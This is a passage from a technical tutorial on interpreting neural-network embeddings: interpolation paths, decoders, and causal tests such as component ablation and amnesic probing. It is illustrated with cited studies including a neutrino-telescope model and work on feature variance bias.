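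An informative path therefore either starts in an earlier layer or ends with a translation of its points back into inputs, as Sankaran's did.

The training method can also produce gradual curves in earlier layers. *Manifold Mixup* introduces a method in which each training step mixes the activations of two samples at a randomly selected layer and trains the network to output their labels mixed in the same proportions. In such a network, a steady change in probability along a path is partly due to the training target.

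### Which layer to start from

Interpolating at an early layer leaves more of the network's computation to observe, but the mixed points are less likely to resemble representations of real samples, because mixing two representations close to the input is much like superimposing two photographs.

Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012), in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, tested whether this problem is less severe in deeper layers. They used handwritten digits and photographs of faces, without labels, to train two kinds of network that can turn hidden activations back into images. They then interpolated between test images and their neighbours in the raw pixels, in the first hidden layer and in the second.

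Interpolating between an image and its nearest neighbour gave results that looked the same at all three levels, but the differences became visible with its 200th nearest neighbour. In one face, the pixel midpoint had two overlapping mouths, while the midpoint from the second layer had only one. The researchers also measured how plausible the midpoints were for neighbours from the 1st to the 500th, using 500 midpoints per plotted value, and the deeper layers again did better.

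A test in which the models generated new faces by random sampling supports the same conclusion. Faces generated from the second layer covered the real test faces much better than those from the first. The log-likelihood rose from 592 to 2,110 for one kind of network and from 604 to 1,909 for the other. These networks were small by current standards and trained to represent the whole image, so the result may not carry over to a classifier that discards much of its input.

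Paths between different classes passed through implausible shapes in the lower layers, but in the deeper layers the image almost jumped from one class to the other. Bengio and colleagues saw this as a strength because little of the path passes through unlikely images. It is less helpful to an analyst looking for a gradual change, because a path may consist entirely of realistic images and still show nothing between the two ends.

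A middle layer is often a sensible compromise. Repeating the analysis at two or three depths shows whether a bend in the logit curve depends on the layer.

### Straight and spherical paths

On a straight path between two embeddings, the middle points tend to be shorter vectors than the endpoints. If both embeddings have length $R$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the midpoint has length $R\cos(\theta/2)$. For two embeddings of length 10 at a right angle, this is about 7.1. The remaining layers may rarely have processed vectors that short, so a change in their output may be due to the length alone.

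A spherical path avoids the shortening by following an arc around the origin:

$$\mathbf{z}(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mathbf{z}_a + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mathbf{z}_b, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{z}_a\cdot\mathbf{z}_b}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}_b\rVert}$$

In the right-angled example, both weights are 0.71 at the midpoint, so the interpolated vector still has length 10. If the embeddings differ in length, the analyst can scale them to length 1 before applying the formula and interpolate the lengths separately.

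Spherical paths suit embeddings whose direction matters more than their length, such as those compared by cosine similarity. They have drawbacks for a PCA map. An arc generally appears as a curve in the plot, so the scores no longer change in proportion to *t*. The arc also depends on where the origin is, so centring the embeddings first changes the path.

Using a spherical path doesn't solve the problem with interpolating in the penultimate layer. The logit no longer changes linearly with *t*, but the endpoint logits, the angle between the two embeddings and the constant *b* still determine its value at every point. For example, if the endpoint logits are −3 and 1, the angle is 90° and *b* = 0, the predicted class changes at *t* ≈ 0.80 in any network.

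### When a path leaves the data

Neither a straight path nor a spherical one is guaranteed to stay where real samples lie. If 500 embeddings are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are about 0.013 apart. The straight midpoint between two embeddings a quarter of the circle apart lies 0.29 inside the circle, about 23 times the distance between neighbours. A spherical path follows the circle only if the circle is centred on the origin.

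The analyst can measure this departure by comparing each point's distance to its nearest real embedding with the typical distance between neighbouring real embeddings:

$$q(t) = \frac{\min_{i\neq a,b}\lVert\mathbf{z}(t)-\mathbf{z}_i\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_i\,\min_{j\neq i}\lVert\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the point is about as close to the data as a typical sample. Unless the two endpoints are left out, the ratio will be small near the ends of every path. Real samples vary in how isolated they are, so it helps to mark the value that only 5% of them exceed. Paths between classes often cross a gap in the penultimate layer, because training pushes the classes apart there.

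In high dimensions, this ratio can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the embeddings have 128 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two random samples are about 16 apart, but their midpoint is only about 13.9 from a third sample. By this measure, the midpoint fits the data better than the real samples do. But its length is about 8, while nearly all samples have lengths close to 11.3. Plotting the length of **z**(*t*) along with *q*(*t*) reveals this problem. The spherical midpoint has a typical length and lies about 16 from the other samples, as a real sample would.

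Another option is to curve the path so that it follows the data. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, train a second network *T* that converts embeddings into vectors of the same length, with coordinates that follow a normal distribution. They can reverse the conversion exactly, so they interpolate on the converted vectors and then convert back:

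$$\mathbf{z}(t) = T^{-1}\big((1-t)\,T(\mathbf{z}_a) + t\,T(\mathbf{z}_b)\big)$$

In their illustration, images decoded from a straight path showed faint traces of both endpoints, while the curved path gave meaningful images throughout. The curved path depends partly on *T*, though, so another conversion that fits the data equally well might produce a different path.

With only a few hundred samples, training *T* may be unrealistic. The analyst can instead link each embedding to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest route from *a* to *b* along these links. Every point on this route is a real sample, but the points are unevenly spaced.

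### Measuring a path when the right answer is known

For most data, nobody knows what the correct intermediate inputs would be. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) introduces a dataset for which they are obvious. Each 32 × 32 pixel image shows a 16-pixel line running outwards from the centre. The images differ only in the line's angle, so a good path between two of them should rotate the line steadily in the shorter direction.

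They tested seven kinds of autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. They decoded evenly spaced points between two codes and matched each result to the most similar real line. Their first measure, Mean Distance, is the average cosine distance between the decoded images and their matches. The second, Smoothness, uses the angles $\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_N$ of the matched lines:

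$$\frac{\max_n(\Lambda_{n+1}-\Lambda_n)}{|\Lambda_1-\Lambda_N|} - \frac{1}{N-1}$$

Zero is the best possible value for both. Suppose a path of 11 images should rotate a line by 90 degrees. If every step is 9 degrees, Smoothness is 9/90 − 1/10 = 0. If the line stays still and then turns the full 90 degrees in one step, Smoothness is 90/90 − 1/10 = 0.9.

The two measures often disagreed. A variational autoencoder, which trains its codes to follow a chosen pattern such as the normal distribution, produced realistic lines that did not rotate along a smooth or short path. Adding dropout to a plain autoencoder gave abrupt changes and a Smoothness of 0.74. An adversarial autoencoder had the best Smoothness of the existing designs, 0.14, but its images deteriorated in the middle of the path. A denoising autoencoder often just faded one line out while fading the other in.

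Berthelot and colleagues then trained an autoencoder specifically to interpolate well. A second network, the critic, receives a decoded mixture and estimates the mixing proportion α. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its inputs while also making the critic's estimate as close to zero as possible:

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert d(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_\alpha)\rVert^2$$

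Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_\alpha$ is the decoded mixture and *d* is the critic. If the autoencoder succeeds, the critic can't distinguish a mixture from an ordinary reconstruction. This design scored best on both measures, though it occasionally rotated a line through the larger angle.

They also tested whether designs that interpolate better produce more useful codes, by training a one-layer classifier on 256-number codes for photographs of house numbers. Accuracy was 85.14% with the new design, 22.74% with the plain autoencoder and 23.48% with raw pixels. But the denoising autoencoder reached 77.89% despite having interpolated poorly between lines, and the adversarial one, the smoothest of the older designs, reached only 22.81%. Smooth interpolation is therefore a poor guide to how much class information the codes contain, at least when the two are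 measured on different datasets.

The new training method is also of limited use for explaining an existing classifier, because it improves paths by changing the codes, and an analyst has to work with the embeddings the classifier already produces.

### Looking up real samples near the path

The most cautious way to see what lies along a path is to list real samples near it. For each sample *i*, the analyst computes its position along the line and its distance from the line:

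$$t_i = \frac{(\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_a)\cdot(\mathbf{z}_b-\mathbf{z}_a)}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_b-\mathbf{z}_a\rVert^2}, \qquad r_i = \lVert\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}(t_i)\rVert$$

If $\mathbf{z}_a$ = (0, 0) and $\mathbf{z}_b$ = (4, 0), a sample at (1, 2) has $t_i$ = 0.25 and $r_i$ = 2. The analyst keeps the samples with $t_i$ between 0 and 1 and a small $r_i$, sorts them by $t_i$ and examines their inputs. The analyst can then quantify a proposed reading such as "the peaks get flatter", for example by computing the rank correlation between peak height and $t_i$ for every pair of endpoints.

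This method uses only real samples, but two neighbours may differ in age, hospital and everything else that varies away from the path. With 500 samples, each path may have only a handful of neighbours. In many dimensions, the nearest samples may be hardly closer to the line than the rest, so the analyst should report $r_i$. If the classes have nearly collapsed to two points, there are no samples in between to look up.

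### Training a decoder

A decoder can show points where no real sample lies. To train one for an existing network, the analyst freezes the network, computes an embedding for every training input, and trains a second model *D* to reproduce the inputs:

$$\min_D\;\sum_i \lVert\mathbf{x}_i - D(\mathbf{z}_i)\rVert^2$$

The decoder has to supply whatever the embedding lacks. If a network ignores colour, red and blue versions of a car may have nearly identical embeddings, and a decoder trained with this loss will make the car purple, the average of the two. A decoder trained to produce realistic images would make it red or blue, which looks more convincing but reveals no more about the network. The method also needs far more data than listing neighbours does. A decoder for the microbiome network, trained on only a few hundred participants, would have trouble learning anything beyond typical curves.

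Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, make the invented details easier to spot. Their decoder is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. It starts from random noise, so it can produce many images from one embedding. During training, it receives an image with added noise ε, along with the embedding **z** of the clean image, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

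$$\lVert h(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\varepsilon,\,\mathbf{z}) - \boldsymbol\varepsilon\rVert$$

To interpret the results, the researchers decode the same embedding several times. They attribute what all the images share to the embedding and what varies to the decoder. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same decoder and rule.

A feature that the samples share may come from the decoder rather than the embedding. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the decoder may put grass in every picture of a cow, even if the network discarded the background. A shared feature is therefore only possibly something the network represents. Variation between samples is stronger evidence that information is missing from the embedding, provided that the decoder makes good use of the embedding.

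One comparison with linear probes supports the rule. Bordes and colleagues examined self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images. These networks consist of a backbone and a small added network, the projector, which users normally remove after training. Images decoded from the backbone varied little, while those from the projector varied much more in details such as an animal's pose. Linear probes on four such networks classified 69.1% to 74.8% of images correctly from the backbone and 61.2% to 64.9% from the projector. Both results suggest that the projector discards information.

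To check that the decoded images were faithful, the researchers passed them back through the original network. For each decoded image, they ranked 50,000 real images by how close their embeddings were to the decoded image's embedding. An average rank of 1 means that the image that supplied the original embedding always came first.

| Network that produced the embedding | Average rank of the original image |
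|---|---|
| DINO, self-supervised | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins, self-supervised | 1.00 |
| SwAV, self-supervised | 1.01 |
| SimCLR, self-supervised | 1.16 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 5.65 |

The classifier's result was still good for a search among 50,000 images but the worst of the five, and analysts most often want to explain classifiers. Its decoded images also reproduced less of the originals' background and style, so more of their content may come from the decoder.

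Bordes and colleagues also interpolated between the DINO embeddings of two photographs and decoded five points along the path. The images were interpretable even where the path combined features that seldom occur together, so the decoder can produce a coherent picture from an unusual embedding. The ranking test covered only embeddings of real images, so it doesn't show whether the network would map such a picture back to the same point on the path.

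### Searching for a matching input

The analyst can also do without a decoder and search for an input whose embedding matches a point on the path:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\;\lVert g_k(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{z}(t)\rVert^2 + \lambda R(\mathbf{x})$$

The search starts from one of the two samples or from noise and changes the input a little at a time by gradient descent. The penalty *R* discourages unrealistic inputs. Without it, the search often ends in patterns that look like noise to a person but have an embedding close to the target.

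An advantage of this method is that the leftover mismatch is informative. If the search closely matches the embeddings at both ends of the path but fails in the middle after many starts, perhaps no realistic input has that embedding. The disadvantages are that every point needs a separate search and that *R* influences the results. Bordes and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind all relied on some constraint to make the images realistic.

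For abundance curves, a natural penalty would discourage jagged changes from day to day, but it would also flatten peaks. Flatter peaks in the middle of the path could therefore be an effect of the penalty. Varying λ and repeating the search from several starting points shows which features depend on these choices.

### Controls for a decoded path

The simplest control is a path between the raw inputs, $\mathbf{x}(t) = (1-t)\,\mathbf{x}_a + t\,\mathbf{x}_b$. Suppose one participant's curve has a single peak of height 10 on day 10 and another's has the same peak on day 30. Their average has two peaks of height 5, so peaks shrink in the middle of the path even without a network. An analyst who saw only a decoded path might wrongly conclude that the network had learned a concept of flatness. If the decoded midpoint looks much like the raw average, as it often did with the denoising autoencoder,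 the embedding has added little. For real neighbours, the analyst can list the samples nearest to the raw path and check whether they show the same trend.

Training a second decoder shows how much of the result depends on the first. The analyst starts it from a different random initialization, preferably with a different design, and keeps only the changes that appear in both decoders' images. Agreement isn't conclusive, because both decoders learn from the same data and could both add grass under every cow. The analyst can also compare the results with those of a decoder trained on the embeddings of an untrained network. Bordes and colleagues include decoded images from an untrained ResNet-50 beside those from trained ones.

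The most direct control is to pass each decoded input back through the network and measure how far its embedding lies from the intended point:

$$e(t) = \frac{\lVert g_k(D(\mathbf{z}(t)))-\mathbf{z}(t)\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_b-\mathbf{z}_a\rVert}$$

If *e* is 0.05 at the ends and 0.4 in the middle, the middle pictures do not represent points on the path. Running the remaining layers on **z**(*t*) should also give the same predicted class as running the whole network on the decoded input.

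Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, report how such a check turned out for a recent decoder. They did not interpolate between two samples. They changed the strength of one sparse autoencoder feature at a time in the image encoders DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and then decoded the result. If feature *k* has activation $x_k$ in an image patch and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, the edited patch vector is

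$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + (\gamma-1)\,x_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 4 makes the feature four times as strong. The vector moves along a straight line as γ varies, so many of the same problems arise. The researchers add only the change to the original vector, which keeps the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the edited vector. They also compare each edited image with a decoded version of the unedited image, so that the decoder's errors affect both.

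Gu and colleagues checked their edits by passing the decoded images back through the encoder. The chosen patch feature had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so a patch edit may have failed even if the decoded image looks persuasive. Features of the class token, which they changed indirectly through combinations of patch features, moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases.

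The same article compares how well decoded edits and real examples explain features. The researchers gave an OpenAI language model evidence about each of 1,000 features, and the model predicted which of two new images activated the feature more strongly. They repeated this for four image collections and both encoders. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for DINOv3.

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
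|---|---|---|---|
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High activation, plus decoded edits | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High and low activation, plus decoded edits | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding decoded edits to both kinds of real image improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but by less than two points. Images with low activation helped more than decoded edits did in all eight settings. An analyst would benefit from comparing real samples from both ends of the path side by side before training a decoder.

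Their experiments also show how easily a point can leave the region that a decoder handles well. To change a class-token feature, they first moved the patch vectors in the direction that raised it fastest. The images began to break down when the change exceeded about 1% of the vectors' overall size. When they moved the vectors along a combination of sparse feature directions instead, the feature's response kept rising almost steadily up to about 20%.

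### How people read interpolated images

In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpolation helps people understand a classifier. They gave 16 computer scientists at Hasselt University two tools, in varying order: a static t-SNE map of the classifier's output layer, and a map from a variational autoencoder. In the second, users could select two points, drag a slider between them, and see the decoded images along with the classifier's predictions. The classifiers sorted handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

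The autoencoder learned from the classifier's training images, so its map shows how those images vary, whereas the t-SNE map comes from the classifier itself. The researchers describe the autoencoder as a proxy and warn that it does not faithfully represent how the classifier divides the space. Their claim that interpolation between existing points always stays within a relevant part of the data is too optimistic, given how some autoencoders behaved on the simple line images.

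In one task, participants had to say what would have to change in an image for the classifier to choose another class. They scored 63% with the static map and 90% with the interactive one. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 4 to 52 percentage points, and Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge that 16 people were too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. Scores did not differ significantly when participants located the boundary between two classes or ranked pairs of classes by similarity. Some participants found class boundaries easier to see with t-SNE, although the researchers warn that its clear clusters can lead to overconfidence.

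In the last task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained no real data. It was blank on the static map, but the interactive tool filled it with generated images that the classifier labelled with high confidence. Nine of the 16 participants ranked this region higher with the interactive tool. Five of them moved it above a region where real classes overlapped, and four moved it above one that contained a single, unambiguous class.

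The classifier's confidence in that region was not evidence that it was accurate, because there were no real samples there to check it against. The researchers recommend clearly marking generated images and showing the distance to the nearest real sample beside them. For an interpolation path, plotting *q*(*t*) under the row of decoded images would show this distance.

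## Testing whether the model uses what the view shows

An analyst who sees diseased samples at one end of a component may conclude that the network uses this component for its diagnosis. That conclusion mixes up three claims, which need different evidence:

- A linear probe can read a property from the embeddings.
- The property accounts for much of the embeddings' variance, and so appears in the leading components.
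- The network's output depends on the property, and changes when the analyst changes the property in the embedding.

A map mainly shows how the embeddings vary, while a probe tests what information can be read from them. To test whether the model's output depends on that information, the analyst has to edit the embedding and see how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this a general principle for research on neural networks, because a probe may find information that no later computation uses.

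### From variance to the logit

With ordinary PCA of unscaled embeddings, each embedding is the average plus a sum of scores times components. A linear head with weights **w** therefore gives

$$o_i = \text{constant} + \sum_k s_{ik}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k)$$

The scores are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of the logit add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(o) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_k)^2$$

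where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of component *k*. Take an embedding in which only two components vary:

| Component | Variance | Product with the head | Contribution to the logit's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 × 4² = 8 |

Component 1 explains 98% of the variance of the embeddings. If its scores are near +5 for one hospital and −5 for the other, the map mainly shows the difference between hospitals, and a probe can predict the hospital perfectly, yet this component has no effect on the logit. Component 2 might have scores near +0.7 for diseased samples and −0.7 for healthy ones. It moves the logit up or down by 2.8 and determines every prediction, but on a plot with equal scales the two classes would look like thin neighbouring strips.

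If the embeddings were standardised before the PCA, the analyst must first multiply each head weight by its neuron's standard deviation. With several classes, **w** should be the difference between the weights of two classes, because a component that raises all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component can make a large contribution without affecting accuracy. For example, a component that moves a logit between 6 and 10 never changes the predicted class if the threshold is 0.

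### Removing a component

Component ablation measures the effect on the predictions themselves, and also works when the rest of the network is not linear:

1. Fit the projection, then freeze both the projection and the network.
2. For each held-out sample *i*, remove component *k* by setting its score to the average, $\mathbf{z}_i' = \mathbf{z}_i - s_{ik}\mathbf{v}_k$. Alternatively, give the sample the score of another randomly chosen sample *m*, $\mathbf{z}_i' = \mathbf{z}_i + (s_{mk}-s_{ik})\mathbf{v}_k$.
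3. Run the rest of the network on $\mathbf{z}_i'$ and record the change in the logits, the share of predictions that flip and the change in accuracy.
4. Repeat with random directions of equal variance.

Suppose a sample has a logit of 1.5 and a score of 0.6 on component 2. Removing the component lowers the logit by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, to −0.9, and the prediction flips.

A random direction in a 128-neuron layer usually has far less variance than a leading component, so removing it hardly disturbs the embeddings and makes any component look important by comparison. The analyst can build a fairer control by mixing other components into a direction with the same variance as the component under test. For example, if that component has a variance of 9 and two others, $\mathbf{v}_a$ and $\mathbf{v}_b$, have variances of 25 and 1, the direction $0.58\,\mathbf{v}_a + 0.82\,\mathbf{v}_b$ also has a variance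 of 9. Repeating this with many mixtures gives a range of effects to compare with the component's own.

No mixture can match the variance of the first component, which is the largest by definition. For this component, the analyst can instead subtract $s_{i1}\mathbf{r}$, which moves each sample just as far along a random unit direction **r**. If **w** has length 5 in a 128-neuron layer, its squared dot product with **r** averages 25/128 ≈ 0.2. Moves with a variance of 25 would then produce logit changes with a variance of about 4.9, compared with 0 for component 1. This control is harsh because it pushes samples along directions in which they normally vary very little.

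Ablation results are hard to interpret without controls such as removing random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with one kind of moral concern damaged a language model's text about that concern more than its text about others. The researchers call the result preliminary because they had not tested random directions for comparison, and intervening on any stable direction might have some effect.

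### Removing a property

If a property such as hospital is spread over many components, removing one leaves most of the information in place. In amnesic probing, the analyst instead trains a linear probe for the property, removes the probe's direction from the embeddings, and measures the change in the network's performance. The original method repeats the first two steps until a new probe can no longer predict the property.

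*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the directions that encode a property and compares the damage to the network's performance with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. If the random directions do as much damage or more, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the property. A second control gives the property back to the network as an explicit input. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

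The original removal method often does badly on these controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested it in three cases, and in two of them removing random directions did more damage. The paper also tested mean projection, which removes the direction joining the class averages, and LEACE, which removes linear information about a property with as small a change as possible. Both did more damage than removing random directions in all three cases, and performance recovered better with them when the researchers restored the property. Either is now a better choice than the original method.

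Information that can be read from a model may have little effect on its predictions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that several language models encoded, in a shared form, whether an answer was correct. Removing this information changed only 1.5% of predictions. Under a more relaxed protocol, removing it changed 5.5%, with a range of 3% to 7% across eight models.

Removal tests whether the network needs the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that activation patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The analyst copies the relevant part of one sample's embedding into another's and checks whether the prediction changes to match the first sample's. The two tests can give different results, for example when two neurons carry the same information and either is enough, so removing one changes nothing.

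### Correlated sparse components

Sparse PCA scores are usually correlated, so the contributions no longer add up. With $c_k = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p}_k$ for the product of the head and the loadings, the part of the logit that the components carry has the variance

$$\sum_k c_k^2\operatorname{Var}(s_k) + 2\sum_{k<m} c_k c_m\operatorname{Cov}(s_k,s_m)$$

In the earlier four-neuron example, the two sparse components have variances of 1.90 and 1.80 and a covariance of 0.6. If both products are 1, the logit's variance is 1.90 + 1.80 + 1.20 = 4.90, and there is no unique way to divide the 1.20 between the components. If the head uses only the first component, the second still has a correlation of 0.32 with the logit, so testing whether the head uses a component requires an ablation.

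When components share neurons, how the analyst removes one also matters. Take the loadings $\mathbf{p}_1$ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and $\mathbf{p}_2$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.36. Subtracting $s_1\mathbf{p}_1$ from the embedding sets the first score to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Projecting the embedding onto the space perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}_1$ instead changes the first score to $-0.36\,s_2$, so the edited embedding still varies along the component the analyst meant to remove.

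The formula uses loadings because changing a score changes the head's input through the loadings. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas make the same distinction for concepts in image classifiers in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). A decoding direction is used to read a concept from an activation vector, and an encoding direction is the direction the vector moves in as the concept gets stronger. They point out that many methods use a decoding direction where an encoding direction would suit better.

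Suppose neuron 1 carries disease plus noise, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise. The best probe for disease subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so its direction is (1, −1). But a change in disease affects only neuron 1, so the encoding direction is (1, 0). A head that uses only neuron 2, with a weight of 1, has a dot product of −1 with the probe's direction, even though disease cannot affect the head's output. The difference between the average embeddings of diseased and healthy samples is a better estimate of the encoding direction if the groups are otherwise similar.

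### Earlier layers

The effect of an earlier layer's component on the output can't be calculated with a fixed product, because the remaining layers are nonlinear. The analyst has to run those layers on the edited activations. If the view shows an average over 50 time steps, the analyst can subtract $s_k\mathbf{v}_k$ from the vector at every time step, which changes the average by exactly that amount. Many other edits would change the average equally but could affect the output differently.

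Information may also appear several layers before it has any effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines dialogues about research plans in which a language model plays both speakers, at four levels of expertise. It found that a probe could detect the partner's expertise in early layers, but changing this information affected the output only past the middle of the network. An attribute that the text stated outright did not show the same delay, so the gap may depend on how much the model has to infer. An analyst who finds no effect at one layer therefore has reason to repeat the test at two or three later ones.

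Even a plausible chain of intermediate steps needs this check. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that probes could read a candidate algorithm's quantities from the layers where the algorithm would need them, but interventions showed that these quantities were not the main intermediate results passed to the output.

### Edited embeddings unlike any real one

Ablation can create embeddings that the network would never produce from a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a simple proof for edits that copy one coordinate from another sample. Suppose the samples of a class fill a disc of radius 1, and two of them lie at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of the first sample into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the disc, 1.27 from its centre. With enough such swaps, some edited points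 are certain to fall outside the disc, even though every coordinate came from a real sample.

Replacing a component's score with its average can also produce an embedding unlike that of any real sample. If half the scores are near −5 and half are near +5, the average is near 0, where there are no samples. Using another sample's score avoids this gap, though the new combination of scores may still be unusual.

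*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, flags unusual edits by their Mahalanobis distance from the average:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

This measure counts a departure as large if the activations normally vary little in that direction. The default threshold is 2, far below the typical sample's distance of 11.3 in the earlier example with 128 independent coordinates. Setting the threshold from the distances of held-out samples is safer. The measure also fails to detect embeddings that fall in the gap between clusters, because setting a PCA score to zero always reduces *D*. The distance to the nearest real embedding, used earlier for interpolation paths, can detect them.

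An unusual embedding can also change the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts how Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed through such a pathway, and how Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens in practice. A change in the output is therefore stronger evidence when edits within the normal range of scores also produce it.

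### Encoded physics that an output head left unused

IceCube is a neutrino telescope made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates a neutrino's direction from the pulses of light it causes. The network summarises each event in a class token with 256 activations. Its output head receives only this vector, so all the information used in the prediction must pass through it.

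The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on simulated events, then used separate events to find, validate and remove features. One feature responded to bright events with few noise-prone pulses. It separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and still separated them after the researchers matched events on pulse count, brightness and direction. PCA found a similar pattern in its tenth component, so an analyst looking only at the first two components would have missed it.

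Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed this feature and groups of related ones. They also trained a new head on the same frozen vectors to predict the size of the direction error.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in the new head's predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that weaken as noise increases | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 features that strengthen as noise increases | −0.01° | −0.085 |

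For comparison, replacing the whole vector with its average moved the predicted direction by about 56°. Removing unrelated features with the same activation frequency raised the error by 0.024°, nearly as much as removing the bright-clean feature did. Copying feature values from clean events into noisy ones left the direction unchanged. These features were readable but had almost no effect on the direction head's output.

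The same features mattered a great deal for the new head. A rise of 0.31 in the log error multiplies one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. A network can therefore use a piece of information for one output but not for another. Keeping the 20% of events for which the head predicted the lowest error reduced the median direction error from 51.3° to 3.2°, whereas keeping the brightest 20% reduced it only to 20.2°.

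The unused information probably comes from an earlier stage of training. PolarBERT first learned to predict an event's total brightness, among other things, and then its direction. A probe explained 99.7% of the variance in brightness before the second stage and 96.0% after it, so training for direction reduced the information only slightly.

Another feature shows why a single ablation can mislead. Its average activation rose with brightness, and setting it to zero raised the direction error by 15.0° on bright, clean events. The error rose whether the researchers weakened or strengthened the feature, so they concluded that it keeps the vector in a form the direction head can handle. The ablation alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the head uses brightness. In one of four autoencoders, a feature of this kind belonged to the group of 194, and removing the group changed the output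 by about 10°.

The study is limited evidence that the model doesn't use brightness, because removing sparse features may leave some brightness information in the vector and the events were simulated. Still, the researchers did far more testing than most embedding maps receive. They tested single features and whole groups, tried both removing features and writing them in, and used several autoencoders.

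### Important features with little variance

A map can also hide information that the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs. The network had two separate outputs: an easy one that copied a single input, and a hard one that indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It got both right on every held-out example.

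Although the outputs were equally accurate, the penultimate layer represented them very differently. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed the experiment, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%. The first two principal components showed two clusters defined entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but accuracy on the hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

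The hard feature was no less important to the model's output. Shifting the embeddings along its direction flipped every hard label without affecting the easy ones, and it required a smaller shift than the easy feature did. The variance formula predicts this. If one feature has a tenth of the variance of another, the head can give both logits the same spread by making its product with the weaker feature √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large.

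Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. First, the network learns easy features earlier, and features it learns earlier take up more variance. Training it on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one narrowed the gap. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the activations, which spreads the variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from every pattern in its inputs.

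Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. A disease subtype could therefore be hard to see on a map just because it is rare.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In convolutional networks without shortcut connections, more of the variance came from an object's colour, the easiest feature to learn, while in ResNets in the same experiment, more came from shape. In networks fully trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, the hard features had slightly more variance. The experiments also used a separate output for each feature. A classifier with only one output may have merged several features before the penultimate layer, leaving no separate hard feature to find there.

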